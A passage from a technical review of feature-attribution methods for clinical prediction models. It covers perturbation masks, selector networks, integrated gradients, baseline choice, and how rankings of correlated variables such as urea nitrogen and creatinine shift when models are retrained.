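A fixed average can mislead when a series has a repeating pattern. If a spike occurs regularly, averaging one away produces an unusual record, and the network's reaction makes an ordinary spike look important. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, therefore replaces the average with the output of a second network, which can fill the gap with another spike. This method is ExtremalMask. The second network, a GRU that reads the record in both directions, trains together with the mask on

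loss = prediction error + λ₁ × sum of mask values + λ₂ × sum of absolute replacement values.

The last term is a penalty that pulls the replacements towards 0, the population average. Without it, the second network could copy the patient's record. The mask could then be 0 everywhere without changing the prediction, and nothing would look important.

Enguehard also tried plain zeros in place of the second network. On MIMIC-III, he hid the top 20% of cells and measured the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions, where a higher value means the hidden cells mattered more. Zeros scored 0.116 and the learned replacements 0.118, compared with 0.097 for Dynamask. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the population's average, which is zero here, instead of the patient's own. Enguehard's explanation is that many measurements vary little during a stay, so the patient's own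 average reveals most of what the mask is supposed to hide.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that filling hidden cells with zeros or averages can create unrealistic series, while learned replacements can stay too close to the original. Their method, ContraLSP, sorts the replacement series into two clusters and trains the replacement network to move each series towards random members of the other cluster and away from its nearest neighbours in its own. Ideally, the hidden cells of a high-risk patient would then resemble those of a low-risk one. But the clustering doesn't use outcomes, so the clusters may reflect something other than risk. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrast may be too weak.

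ContraLSP's mask consists of stochastic gates, with a penalty on the expected number of open ones. For each variable, a small network uses the trend over time to smooth the gates. This smoothing seems to matter more than the contrastive training. On artificial data where the important cells are known, average precision (the share of highlighted cells that are important, averaged over cut-offs) was 0.90 for the full method, 0.88 without the contrastive training and 0.77 without the trend network. A second artificial dataset showed the same pattern.

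### How much the masks differ on MIMIC-III

All three methods have been tested in much the same way on hospital data. A GRU with 200 units predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data, and the researchers replace each patient's highest-scoring cells and run the model again. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 22,988 admissions, replacing 20% of the cells, or about 298 per patient. The table shows the share of patients whose predicted class (death or survival, with a cut-off of 50%) stayed the same, and the average fall in the probability of that class, known as comprehensiveness.

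| Method | Same class, patient's average | Fall in probability | Same class, zeros | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | −0.1 points | 97.1% | −0.4 points |
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 0.4 points | 97.6% | 0.6 points |
| ExtremalMask | 98.2% | 1.5 points | 94.3% | 10.8 points |
| ContraLSP | 98.0% | 2.4 points | 92.8% | 17.4 points |

Replacing a fifth of the record with the patient's average changed the predicted class for 10 patients in 1,000 under Dynamask, 18 under ExtremalMask and 20 under ContraLSP. The difference between ExtremalMask and ContraLSP is no bigger than the standard deviation between runs. With zeros as the replacement, the difference is 15 patients in 1,000, but ContraLSP's standard deviation is 20. These two methods differ more clearly in comprehensiveness.

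Changes in the predicted class are a coarse measure here because most patients survive, and hiding data generally pulls a prediction towards the average, which is also survival. The changes probably come mainly from the few patients who the network predicted would die, so results for those patients alone would be more informative. The choice of replacement values also favours some methods. Zeros resemble the values that ExtremalMask learns to insert, while Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask with the same averages they had used to fit its masks. ExtremalMask beat Dynamask with both replacements, so its lead doesn't depend on the use of zeros.

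Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. When Enguehard lowered λ₁ from 1 to 0.01, with λ₂ at 1 and zeros as the replacement, the share of unchanged predictions in the hospital test fell from 94.7% to 88.1%, which looks like a large improvement. On artificial data, the same change cut ExtremalMask's average precision from 0.89 to 0.51. A setting that does well in the hospital test can therefore highlight many irrelevant cells.

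Results on the artificial data are also unstable across papers. On versions of the same two-state simulation, Dynamask's average precision was 0.88 in its own paper, 0.71 in Enguehard's and 0.36 in Liu and colleagues'. The average precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.56 in the Dynamask paper to 0.92 and 0.93 in the other two. Enguehard attributes differences from the original results to problems in Dynamask's code.

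*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests Dynamask against a newer method based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a few active components. In one MIMIC-III comparison, comprehensiveness averaged over several shares of hidden cells was 0.016 for Dynamask, 0.085 for integrated gradients and up to 0.143 for the new method. But when only the top 10% of cells were kept, the prediction changed by 0.048 with the cells Dynamask selected and by 0.118 with those integrated gradients selected. Correlated hours could produce both results, because one reading is enough to preserve a prediction, but removing it has little effect while near-copies remain.

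### Why the late hours stand out

Dynamask's masks for MIMIC-III patients highlight mostly late hours. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the network making its prediction after hour 48 and to the short memory of recurrent networks. Enguehard found the same pattern with ExtremalMask. He then hid the last 12 hours of data for patients the network had predicted would die, and every prediction switched to survival. Hiding early hours had little effect.

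The data could also produce this pattern. Recent results may be more informative about whether a patient will die. Where a developer carries laboratory results forward, hour 48 also already contains the latest one, so earlier copies add nothing. Fitting masks to a network that reads all the hours at once, such as a transformer, would help distinguish these explanations from short memory.

Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,158 intensive care stays near Madrid, 605 of them with multidrug-resistant bacteria, in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance*. Dynamask gave high scores to mechanical ventilation and to the number of other patients in the unit with resistant bacteria, as permutation importance had. In a separate test, the researchers added noise to one day at a time and found that days 2 and 3 mattered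 most. This seems to reverse the pattern above, but each infected patient's record ends on the day of the positive culture, and many patients developed resistance within 72 hours, so day 3 was late in their records.

### Selectors that produce a mask in one pass

At 3.58 seconds each, masks for the roughly 4,600 patients in Dynamask's test set take more than four hours. A selector network is much faster, because after training it reads a record and outputs a mask in a single pass. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, is a selector for static tables. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes its three networks:

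- The selector reads all of a patient's variables and gives each one a probability of staying visible.
- The predictor sees only the visible variables and predicts the outcome.
- The baseline network sees every variable, and its predictions make the selector's training less noisy.

INVASE trains its selector and predictor together to predict the outcome well, with a penalty on the number of variables the predictor sees. Because the predictor learns from real outcomes and not from an existing network's outputs, INVASE doesn't measure how much that network relies on a variable. Researchers have used INVASE to identify variables involved in individual patients' risk of death, and *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) adapts it to breast cancer diagnosis.

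Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, object that the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of mask. In the two-marker example, with death as the outcome, a selector could read both markers, then show only urea nitrogen for patients likely to die and only creatinine for the rest. The predictor could ignore the values and predict from which marker is visible. Its predictions would be accurate, but the mask would not explain why one patient is at higher risk. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the variables fully determine the outcome, and there are at least as many variables as classes, the best joint solution shows at most one variable per patient. With uncertain outcomes, different combinations of visible variables can encode different levels of risk.

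They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. L2X, a similar method, identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time while showing its predictor a single pixel. A separately trained predictor given the same pixels was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, which selected more pixels, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with a separately trained one.

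Joint training can also hide a variable that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use troponin to choose which scan to show the predictor, while hiding troponin itself. The predictor can then infer from the choice of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so troponin never appears in the explanation. In three artificial tables with a variable of this kind, INVASE selected it for only 38% to 47% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

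Their fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks that keep each variable with probability ½, regardless of the patient's values. These masks carry no information about the outcome, so the predictor has to learn from the visible values. The selector is trained with this predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices. REAL-X selected the branching variable every time, and a separately trained predictor reached 86.7% using its digit selections. It also selected more irrelevant variables, which made up 10.7% of its choices in one of the artificial tables, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

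This repair would be harder to apply to hourly records. If each of 1,488 cells stays visible with probability ½, nearly every training mask shows about half the record, and the chance of hiding all 48 heart rates is 1 in 2⁴⁸. The predictor would never train on the sparse masks that a selector should produce, so it would have to extrapolate. Random masks would suit such records better if they hid whole variables or long stretches of time and varied in how much they hid.

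Dynamask avoids the encoding problem because the network it explains is fixed and can't learn to read the mask, but that network's output may be erratic for unrealistic records. ExtremalMask is more vulnerable to the encoding problem because its replacement network takes the whole record as input and could encode information about the prediction in the hidden cells. The penalty on replacement values limits this but does not rule it out.

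Newer selectors are designed to prevent encoding. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) chooses variables one at a time, making a prediction and deciding whether to stop at each step. If each choice depends only on the variables already visible, it can't reveal anything about the hidden ones. *Hide&Seek* (2026) blends each variable with a random replacement value. If the altered records have the same distribution as real ones, the predictor can't distinguish replacements from original values, so the mask can't carry a code. But drawing each variable's replacement separately can break the correlations between variables. For example, high urea nitrogen beside low creatinine suggests that one of them is a replacement. *Hide&Seek* still reports no leakage in its experiments, even with highly correlated variables.

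## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients on clinical inputs

Fitting a Dynamask mask to one patient's record takes about 1,000 runs of the network. Gradient methods need much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the predicted risk with respect to every input. Each derivative is the rate at which the risk changes when one input changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Holding the others fixed is unrealistic when variables are correlated. In real patients, for example, urea nitrogen rarely changes while creatinine stays the same.

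### Three scores from one derivative

Saliency is the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f is the network's output and xᵢ is one input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a network's classification. Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the input's value, much as a statistician multiplies a regression coefficient by a patient's measurement.

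Both scores use only the slope at the patient's own values, and the slope there may be flat. Suppose a network's predicted risk of death depends on lactate alone:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 4)),

where x is lactate in standard deviations above the average. The risk is 50% at x = 2 and 99.8% at x = 5. The curve has levelled off by x = 5, so the derivative is 0.005 there, compared with 0.5 at x = 2. Saliency makes lactate look a hundred times less important for the sicker patient, although lactate is the only reason for that patient's high risk.

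Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the patient's record and x′ is the baseline. In practice, a developer replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose a baseline record.
2. Create a series of records along the straight line from the baseline to the patient, moving all the inputs in the same proportion.
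3. Compute each input's derivative at each of these records, and average the results.
4. Multiply each input's average derivative by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value.

In the lactate example, with average lactate as the baseline, five steps give derivatives of 0.21, 0.50, 0.21, 0.035 and 0.005. Multiplying their average by 5, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives 0.96. Fifty steps give 0.978, and the exact answer is 0.980.

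| Lactate | Risk | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.980 |

The last column equals the patient's risk minus the baseline's risk. With several inputs, their integrated gradients add up to that difference, a property called completeness. Gradient times input lacks this property and gives lactate a score of 1.0 in a patient whose total risk is 0.5. Completeness lets a developer check whether the number of steps is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

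Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two marker values and the baseline is zero for both, so the output rises above zero only when both markers do. For a patient with values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first marker, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

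Some of the flatness comes from explaining a probability. The log-odds in the lactate example are 2x − 4, and their derivative is 2 for every patient. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) explains the probability, so a study that explains the log-odds could get quite different saliency scores for the same network. Switching to log-odds does not remove any flat regions inside the network itself.

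### Units and missing measurements

Saliency depends on the unit of measurement. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L, so switching to µmol/L makes the derivative about 88 times smaller without changing any prediction. Standardising the inputs gives derivatives per standard deviation, which are easier to compare across variables. However, creatinine values vary more in a hospital with more dialysis patients, so creatinine would have a higher saliency there, even with the same network.

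Gradient times input doesn't change when a unit is rescaled, but it depends on where the unit's zero lies. If the risk rises by d per degree Celsius, a temperature of 37 °C gets a score of 37d, while the same temperature in Fahrenheit (98.6 °F) gets 54.8d. Integrated gradients depend on neither the unit's scale nor its zero point, as long as the baseline describes the same patient in both units.

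*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested several ways of preparing inputs on artificial tables. For most attribution methods, standardising numeric variables and giving each category its own 0-or-1 column produced the most accurate scores. The artificial variables were uncorrelated and did not interact, so the result may not carry over to hospital records.

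Missingness indicators are harder to handle because they only take the values 0 and 1. The derivative at 1 describes a change to 0.99, which has no clinical meaning. If the baseline is a patient with no lactate measurement, the path of integrated gradients passes through records in which lactate is half measured. The training data contained no such records, so the network's derivatives there may be erratic. The scores still add up to the correct total, but that total may be divided wrongly between lactate and the other inputs.

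### Scores for diagnosis codes

A model's output has no derivative with respect to a diagnosis code, because codes are discrete. Gradient methods usually take the derivative with respect to each number in the code's embedding instead, then combine the results. If the embedding of "diabetes" has three numbers with integrated gradients of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.05, their sum is 0.15. Adding the absolute values would give 0.55, which breaks completeness and favours codes whose integrated gradients have opposite signs.

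In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) treat the derivative as undefined for categorical variables in clinical tables, so they score these variables by attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes when a transformer combines them. For numeric variables, they rescale the attention and gradient-times-input scores and average them. The ranking therefore mixes two definitions of importance, and a numeric variable and a categorical one with equal scores may not be equally important to the model.

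Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, sum integrated gradients over the embedding. Their model represents a laboratory result by adding two embeddings, one for the test and one for the value's decile in the population. So a single score for creatinine covers both the doctor's decision to order the test and the result, as does a permutation score computed by shuffling a value and its indicator together.

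### One patient, three baselines

Consider a 75-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 40 mg/dL whose doctor has ordered a lactate test. Suppose a model's log-odds of death are a constant plus 0.04 × age, plus 0.03 × urea nitrogen, plus 0.8 if a lactate result exists. Because the model is linear, each input's integrated gradient is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Age | Urea nitrogen | Lactate indicator |
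|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | **3.00** | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Population mean (age 65, urea nitrogen 24, lactate indicator 0.25) | 0.40 | 0.48 | **0.60** |
| Same tests, median values (age 66, urea nitrogen 20) | 0.36 | **0.60** | 0 |

The top-ranked input differs for each baseline. All three rows are correct, but each compares the patient with a different reference patient. In the first row, the reference is a newborn with a urea nitrogen of zero.

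Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image. Medicine has no obvious equivalent. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) points out that it makes little sense to speak of a prostate cancer patient whose features contain no information, and uses the average patient instead. *TIMING* (2025) says that zero is the typical baseline for time series, which also represents the average patient when the variables are standardised.

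Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, used the kind of baseline in the table's last row. They predicted death from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III stays, using 100 common measurements and their missingness indicators. Their baseline patient has the same measurements at the same times, but every value is the median. This avoids half-measured results, but every indicator scores zero because it is identical in the patient and the baseline. The network did use the indicators, since removing them and retraining lowered the AUC from 0.867 to 0.858. Scores from this baseline therefore measure how the test results affected the prediction, but not the effect of ordering the tests.

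An average baseline can also hide an abnormal value. Healthy adults usually have a urea nitrogen below about 20 mg/dL, but a patient at 24, the population mean in the table, would score zero. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe the same failure in medical images, where a black baseline matches the dark areas that indicate disease. They instead use a generated healthy version of each patient's image as the baseline. On three datasets, this baseline gave more faithful scores than zeros, noise, blurred images or randomly chosen training images.

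Geiger and colleagues note that Duell and colleagues had already used such baselines for tabular medical records but had not compared them with alternatives. In risk prediction, using a patient's healthy counterpart as the baseline would also give age a score of zero, however much it raises the risk, because the healthy version of a 75-year-old is still 75.

Tests on ordinary tabular data confirm that the choice of baseline matters, but they do not identify a best one. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that the baseline can significantly change how well the scores separate important variables from unimportant ones, and they criticised the routine use of zeros. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), zeros generally did worse than each variable's minimum value across five public tabular datasets. *Toward Understanding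 the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* attributes most of the disagreement between methods to their different baselines. A published ranking from integrated gradients is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names its baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that studies should always report it.

### From local scores to a global ranking

The simplest way to get a global ranking is to average each variable's signed scores over all patients. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025), a study of resistant bacteria in an Irish hospital, averages integrated gradients over patients for each of several networks. But with the average patient as the baseline, positive and negative scores can cancel. In the two-marker example, urea nitrogen's integrated gradient is x₁, so its average is 0, and the average would still be 0 if the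 weight were ten times larger.

Averaging absolute values gives 0.80 if the markers are normally distributed, and this number grows with the weight. But absolute values lose the direction of each effect, a problem Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) note about saliency in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*. Absolute values also prevent random errors from cancelling. If erratic derivatives give a useless variable a score of +0.1 in half the patients and −0.1 in the other half, its average absolute score is 0.1 no matter how many patients the study includes, so it would outrank a variable that adds 0.05 to everyone's risk.

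With hourly records, there is also a choice between adding a variable's scores across hours with their signs and taking absolute values first. Suppose a network responds to the change in heart rate between two hours, with derivatives of +1 and −1. If both heart rates are 2 standard deviations above average, the scores against an average baseline are +2 and −2. Adding them gives 0, which correctly reflects that the heart rate did not change. Taking absolute values first gives 4. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* reports average absolute scores alongside separate lists of the inputs that raise and lower the risk, which preserves more of the information.

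Du and colleagues average signed scores and penalise rare codes. They multiply the average by 1 − k/n for a code that appears n times, or by 0 if n is below k. With k = 30, a code that appears 60 times keeps half its score, and one that appears 3,000 times keeps 99%. Signed averages make sense for most codes because their baseline is a zero embedding, which represents the absence of the code. For laboratory results the baseline is the median band, and the scores for high and low results could cancel in the average, so Du and colleagues score low, moderate and high results separately.

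They also rank the tests by the slope of a straight line fitted to each test's scores across the ten bands. This ranking would miss a U-shaped effect like that of the white blood cell count in the Boston data.

### Asthma and anaemia in structured records

Du and colleagues explain the predictions of BERT-LER, a transformer that takes a patient's history as a sequence of codes. They pre-trained it on about half of a database of 75 million patients. One task was to predict which of 27,826 patients with controlled asthma would lose control of it in the following year. BERT-LER's AUC was 0.682, compared with 0.647 for boosted decision trees.

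The highest-ranking inputs included codes for asthma severity, albuterol inhalers, combined steroid inhalers, montelukast, obesity and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Albuterol's importance is split among several product codes, so its combined rank is probably higher than that of any single code.

The high score for COPD is strange. Du and colleagues explain it by the overlap between the two diseases, but their study design excludes anyone with evidence of COPD before the prediction date, so its code should hardly appear in the inputs. The score may therefore come from a fault in how they selected the patients. The chance of finding such faults is a good reason to run this kind of analysis even when the list looks medically sensible.

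Du and colleagues warn that laboratory scores may reflect why a doctor ordered a test. Their own comparison suggests that this matters a great deal for asthma, since removing the test results but keeping the test codes lowered the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.676. On a separate Stanford dataset for predicting anaemia from earlier records, removing the results lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.787, so the anaemia scores are more likely than the asthma scores to describe physiology. High red blood cell counts shifted the prediction towards a normal result, while female sex, childhood and very old age shifted it towards an abnormal one.

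### Substance-use risk and the trouble with ratios

*BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) predicted alcohol and substance use disorders from the previous 15 months of records. The study included 9,310 American patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 65,643 with depression, 20.6% of whom developed such a disorder. The AUC was about 0.965 in both groups.

Their baseline replaces every code with a blank token but keeps the timing of the patient's visits. Timing therefore scores zero, as the indicators do in Zhang and colleagues' study, even though the network relied on it heavily. Timing was the most useful addition to the model. In the depression group, adding the number of days between visits to a version given only their order raised the AUC from 0.883 to 0.965.

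To rank codes globally, Lee and colleagues divide each code's average score among correctly predicted cases by its average among correctly predicted controls. They drop codes whose two averages have opposite signs, and treat ratios above 1 as signs of higher risk and those below 1 as signs of lower risk. In the depression group, the ratio was 50.7 for an abnormal lymphocyte share, 9.8 for high blood pressure and 0.01 for naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose. In the PTSD group, the ratio for the opioid hydrocodone was 138.

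These ratios don't measure how much the network relies on a code, because a code with averages of 0.0010 and 0.0001 gets the same ratio of 10 as one with averages of 0.10 and 0.01. If the control average is close to zero, the ratio can be very large. The direction can also be wrong. Averages of −0.10 and −0.02 give a ratio of 5, which counts as higher risk under the method, although the code lowers the prediction in both groups. The published table lists flatulence among the signs of high risk with a ratio of 0.06, which contradicts the study's rule.

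The reported patient counts are another reason for caution. Cases make up 19% of the patients counted with high blood pressure and 21% of those counted with naloxone, close to the 20.6% in the whole depression group, so neither code alone distinguishes cases from controls well. Either code could still matter in combination with others, but Lee and colleagues' explanations of how each one raises or lowers the risk need stronger evidence than these ratios.

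### Why correlation leaves the derivatives uncertain

In the two-marker example, the derivatives are the model's weights. Suppose training produces weights of (1 + c, 1 − c) instead of (1, 1). The predictions then differ from the best ones by c(x₁ − x₂). Because the markers' difference has a variance of only 0.2, the squared error rises by 0.2c².

If the noise has variance 1, a model with c = 0.5 has an error of 1.05 instead of 1, and urea nitrogen's saliency is three times creatinine's. At c = 1 the weights are (2, 0) and the error is 1.2, but creatinine has no saliency. Above c = 1, creatinine's derivative is negative, as if high values protected patients. Raising both weights by c adds 3.8c² to the error, 19 times as much as moving c from creatinine's weight to urea nitrogen's. The data therefore determine the sum of the two derivatives well and their difference poorly, which is why retraining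 can reverse the saliency order of correlated markers.

Integrated gradients have the same weakness. For a patient with both markers at 2 and a baseline of zeros, the scores are 2(1 + c) and 2(1 − c). These add up to 4 for any c, so summing the scores of correlated variables gives developers a much more reliable number. Permutation importance is no more reliable when variables are shuffled one at a time. With c = 0.5, the two markers score 4.35 and 0.55, a wider gap than between their saliencies, while shuffling them together still gives 7.6.

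Something similar may have happened to the kidney tests in the asthma study. Du and colleagues found that higher urea nitrogen and a higher estimated filtration rate both lowered the predicted risk. They suggest that healthy kidneys reflect better general health. This explanation fits the filtration rate but not urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail. A model with c above 1 would give two correlated inputs contradictory signs, although the reasons for ordering the tests could also be responsible. Du and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients can spread importance across correlated codes. They did not test the scores' faithfulness or stability quantitatively.

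A variable can also get a large derivative because it corrects another one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case in which the first input is the signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1 and the two inputs have equal saliency. Creatinine is a possible clinical example, because it depends on muscle mass as well as kidney function. A model could use a measure of muscle mass to correct creatinine even if muscle mass had no association with the outcome.

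*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats such a score as an error because it defines importance by a variable's association with the outcome. But the score is correct for a developer who wants to know what the model uses, and the variable does add information once the other input is known. The score would mislead only someone who read the ranking as a list of risk factors.

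### Smoothing and baselines drawn from the data

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the derivatives over many copies of an input, each with a little random noise added. This produces cleaner maps on images. It could also help with a clinical network whose derivatives fluctuate from one patient to the next, but it can't determine how to divide weight between two correlated markers. In a linear model, every copy has the same derivatives, so the average is still (1 + c, 1 − c).

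Independent noise also separates markers that normally move together. If each marker in the example receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the markers differ by more than 1.34 in about 11% of the noisy copies, compared with about 0.27% of real patients. The average then includes derivatives at points where the network extrapolates.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with many patients drawn from the training data and averages the results. This removes the need to invent a patient without information. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for those baselines. But in the two-marker example, the method gives exactly the same scores as using the population mean as the baseline, including the arbitrary c.

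Unlike shuffling, a straight path between two real patients does not create patients with high urea nitrogen and low creatinine unless one of the two already had that combination, because the gap between the markers never exceeds the larger of the two patients' own gaps. But the derivative at each point still measures how the output changes when one marker moves alone. The training data contain few examples of that, so the derivatives may be unreliable even at realistic points.

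Plain derivatives can still be useful for tasks about small changes to an input, such as finding a change that would alter the prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, saliency and SmoothGrad sometimes beat integrated gradients and SHAP on such tasks. Plain derivatives are less suited to explaining why a patient's risk is already high.

### Recent hours in recurrent networks

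Because a recurrent network passes information along hour by hour, the derivative for hour 1 of a 48-hour stay is a product that includes 47 factors, one for each step to the end. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that in an LSTM with small recurrent weights, each factor is roughly

oₜ × (1 − tanh² cₜ) × fₜ,

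where cₜ is the network's memory at hour t, and the output gate oₜ and forget gate fₜ are both between 0 and 1. If every factor is 0.9, a measurement at hour 1 has 0.7% of the saliency of an otherwise identical one at hour 48.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial series with 100 steps, where they knew which steps determined the class. When steps 30 to 70 mattered, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used those steps, but the overlap between its saliency and the important inputs was 0.000. When only the first 30 steps mattered, the overlap was also 0.000, but the LSTM classified just 53.4% correctly. It had barely learned the task, so low saliency for the early steps may have been accurate.

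Their overlap measure compares the size of the derivatives with the size of the inputs, so it can be close to zero just because a confident network has small derivatives everywhere. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with measures of precision and recall and still found that an LSTM's saliency identified late inputs better than early ones. A training method designed to improve saliency removed the bias. Ismail and colleagues removed it by giving the network direct access to earlier inputs at each step, which shortens the chain of factors. Transformers also have direct connections to early events.

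Some of the emphasis on late hours in hospital data is probably real, because Enguehard saw the same pattern in a test that hid the last 12 hours. That test replaces whole stretches of the record, so unlike saliency, it does not depend on tiny changes to the input.

Integrated gradients also offer some protection. If a patient differs from the baseline only in the first 12 hours, integrated gradients attribute the entire difference in risk to those hours because of completeness, even if saliency at the patient's own values is almost zero there. If early and late hours both differ from the baseline, completeness does not determine how the difference in risk is divided between them. Hiding the early hours is then a better check on whether the network used them.

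## Why rankings of correlated variables change when a model is retrained

After retraining, a hospital's network may predict as well as before, but the importance ranking of urea nitrogen and creatinine may reverse. Permutation importance, learnable dropout and gradient saliency all depend on the weights the network learns for the two markers, so the rankings from all three methods can change.

### Two good models with opposite rankings

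Suppose training on the two-marker example produces the weights (1.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 1). Because the difference between the markers has a variance of 0.2, the squared error rises by 0.6² × 0.2 = 0.072, about 2% of the signal's variance of 3.8. A model with weights (0.4, 1.6) has the same error, and the two models' predictions have a correlation of 0.96.

The table shows the results for the model with weights (1.6, 0.4).

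| Method | Urea nitrogen | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4.93 | 0.37 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Saliency | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Penalty λ above which learnable dropout drops the marker | 3.52 | 0.21 |

To get the first number, shuffle urea nitrogen. Apart from the noise, the error becomes x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 1.6x₁′, which has a variance of 5.00. Subtracting the 0.072 that was there before the shuffle leaves 4.93. (The formula 2β² would give 5.12, but it only holds for least-squares weights.)

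All four methods put urea nitrogen first. In the mirror model the two columns swap, so all four put creatinine first. Both rankings are correct, because each model relies more on its top-ranked marker. But some methods exaggerate the imbalance. In the first model, urea nitrogen has four times creatinine's weight but 13 times its permutation score. With learnable dropout, the best mask for any λ between 0.21 and 3.52 keeps only urea nitrogen.

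### The range of importance across good models

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among these models, a range they call model class reliance.

With linear models and a tolerance of 0.072, each marker's permutation score ranges from 0.37 to 4.93. Raising the tolerance to 0.2, about 5% of the signal's variance, widens the range to roughly 0 to 7.6, because a model with weights (2, 0) now qualifies. A low minimum means some good model hardly uses the variable, so only a minimum well above zero shows that every good model relies on it.

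*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each model's scores for all the variables together. In the example, the records would show that whenever one marker's score is low, the other's is high. Separate ranges for the two markers omit this relationship, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a good model can ignore both at once.

Fisher and colleagues give procedures for finding the range for linear and kernel regressions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* that searching the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks. Researchers instead retrain a network many times and keep the versions that perform well. This finds only models that their training procedure reaches, so the observed range is probably too narrow.

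Simple clinical models are easier to explore than deep ones. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* examined 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions for predicting death in MIMIC data. Its ranking shared six of its top seven variables with a SHAP ranking of the best model, but most of the lower ranks differed. The intervals across models suggested that the variables ranked fifth to seventh were about equally important and that the last five had no statistically significant importance, whereas a ranking from the best model alone would have put all of these variables in a definite order.

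### Randomness in the method, the training and the patients

A ranking can change because the importance method uses random numbers, because training uses them, or because the data contain different patients. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the first two causes by using one random seed for training and another for the sampling inside SHAP, so researchers can vary one while keeping the other fixed.

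In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) isolated the randomness of the explanation method by keeping each model fixed. They reran several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset, then counted how many top-ranked variables had clearly separate scores. On diabetes data, SHAP's scores were almost identical in every run. They also tested LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around one patient. On heart-disease data with a random forest, SHAP had at least as many clearly separated top ranks as LIME for 74% of patients, and LIME had at least as many as SHAP for 36%. Developers can usually reduce this kind of randomness with little extra computation by using more samples or, for permutation importance, more shuffles.

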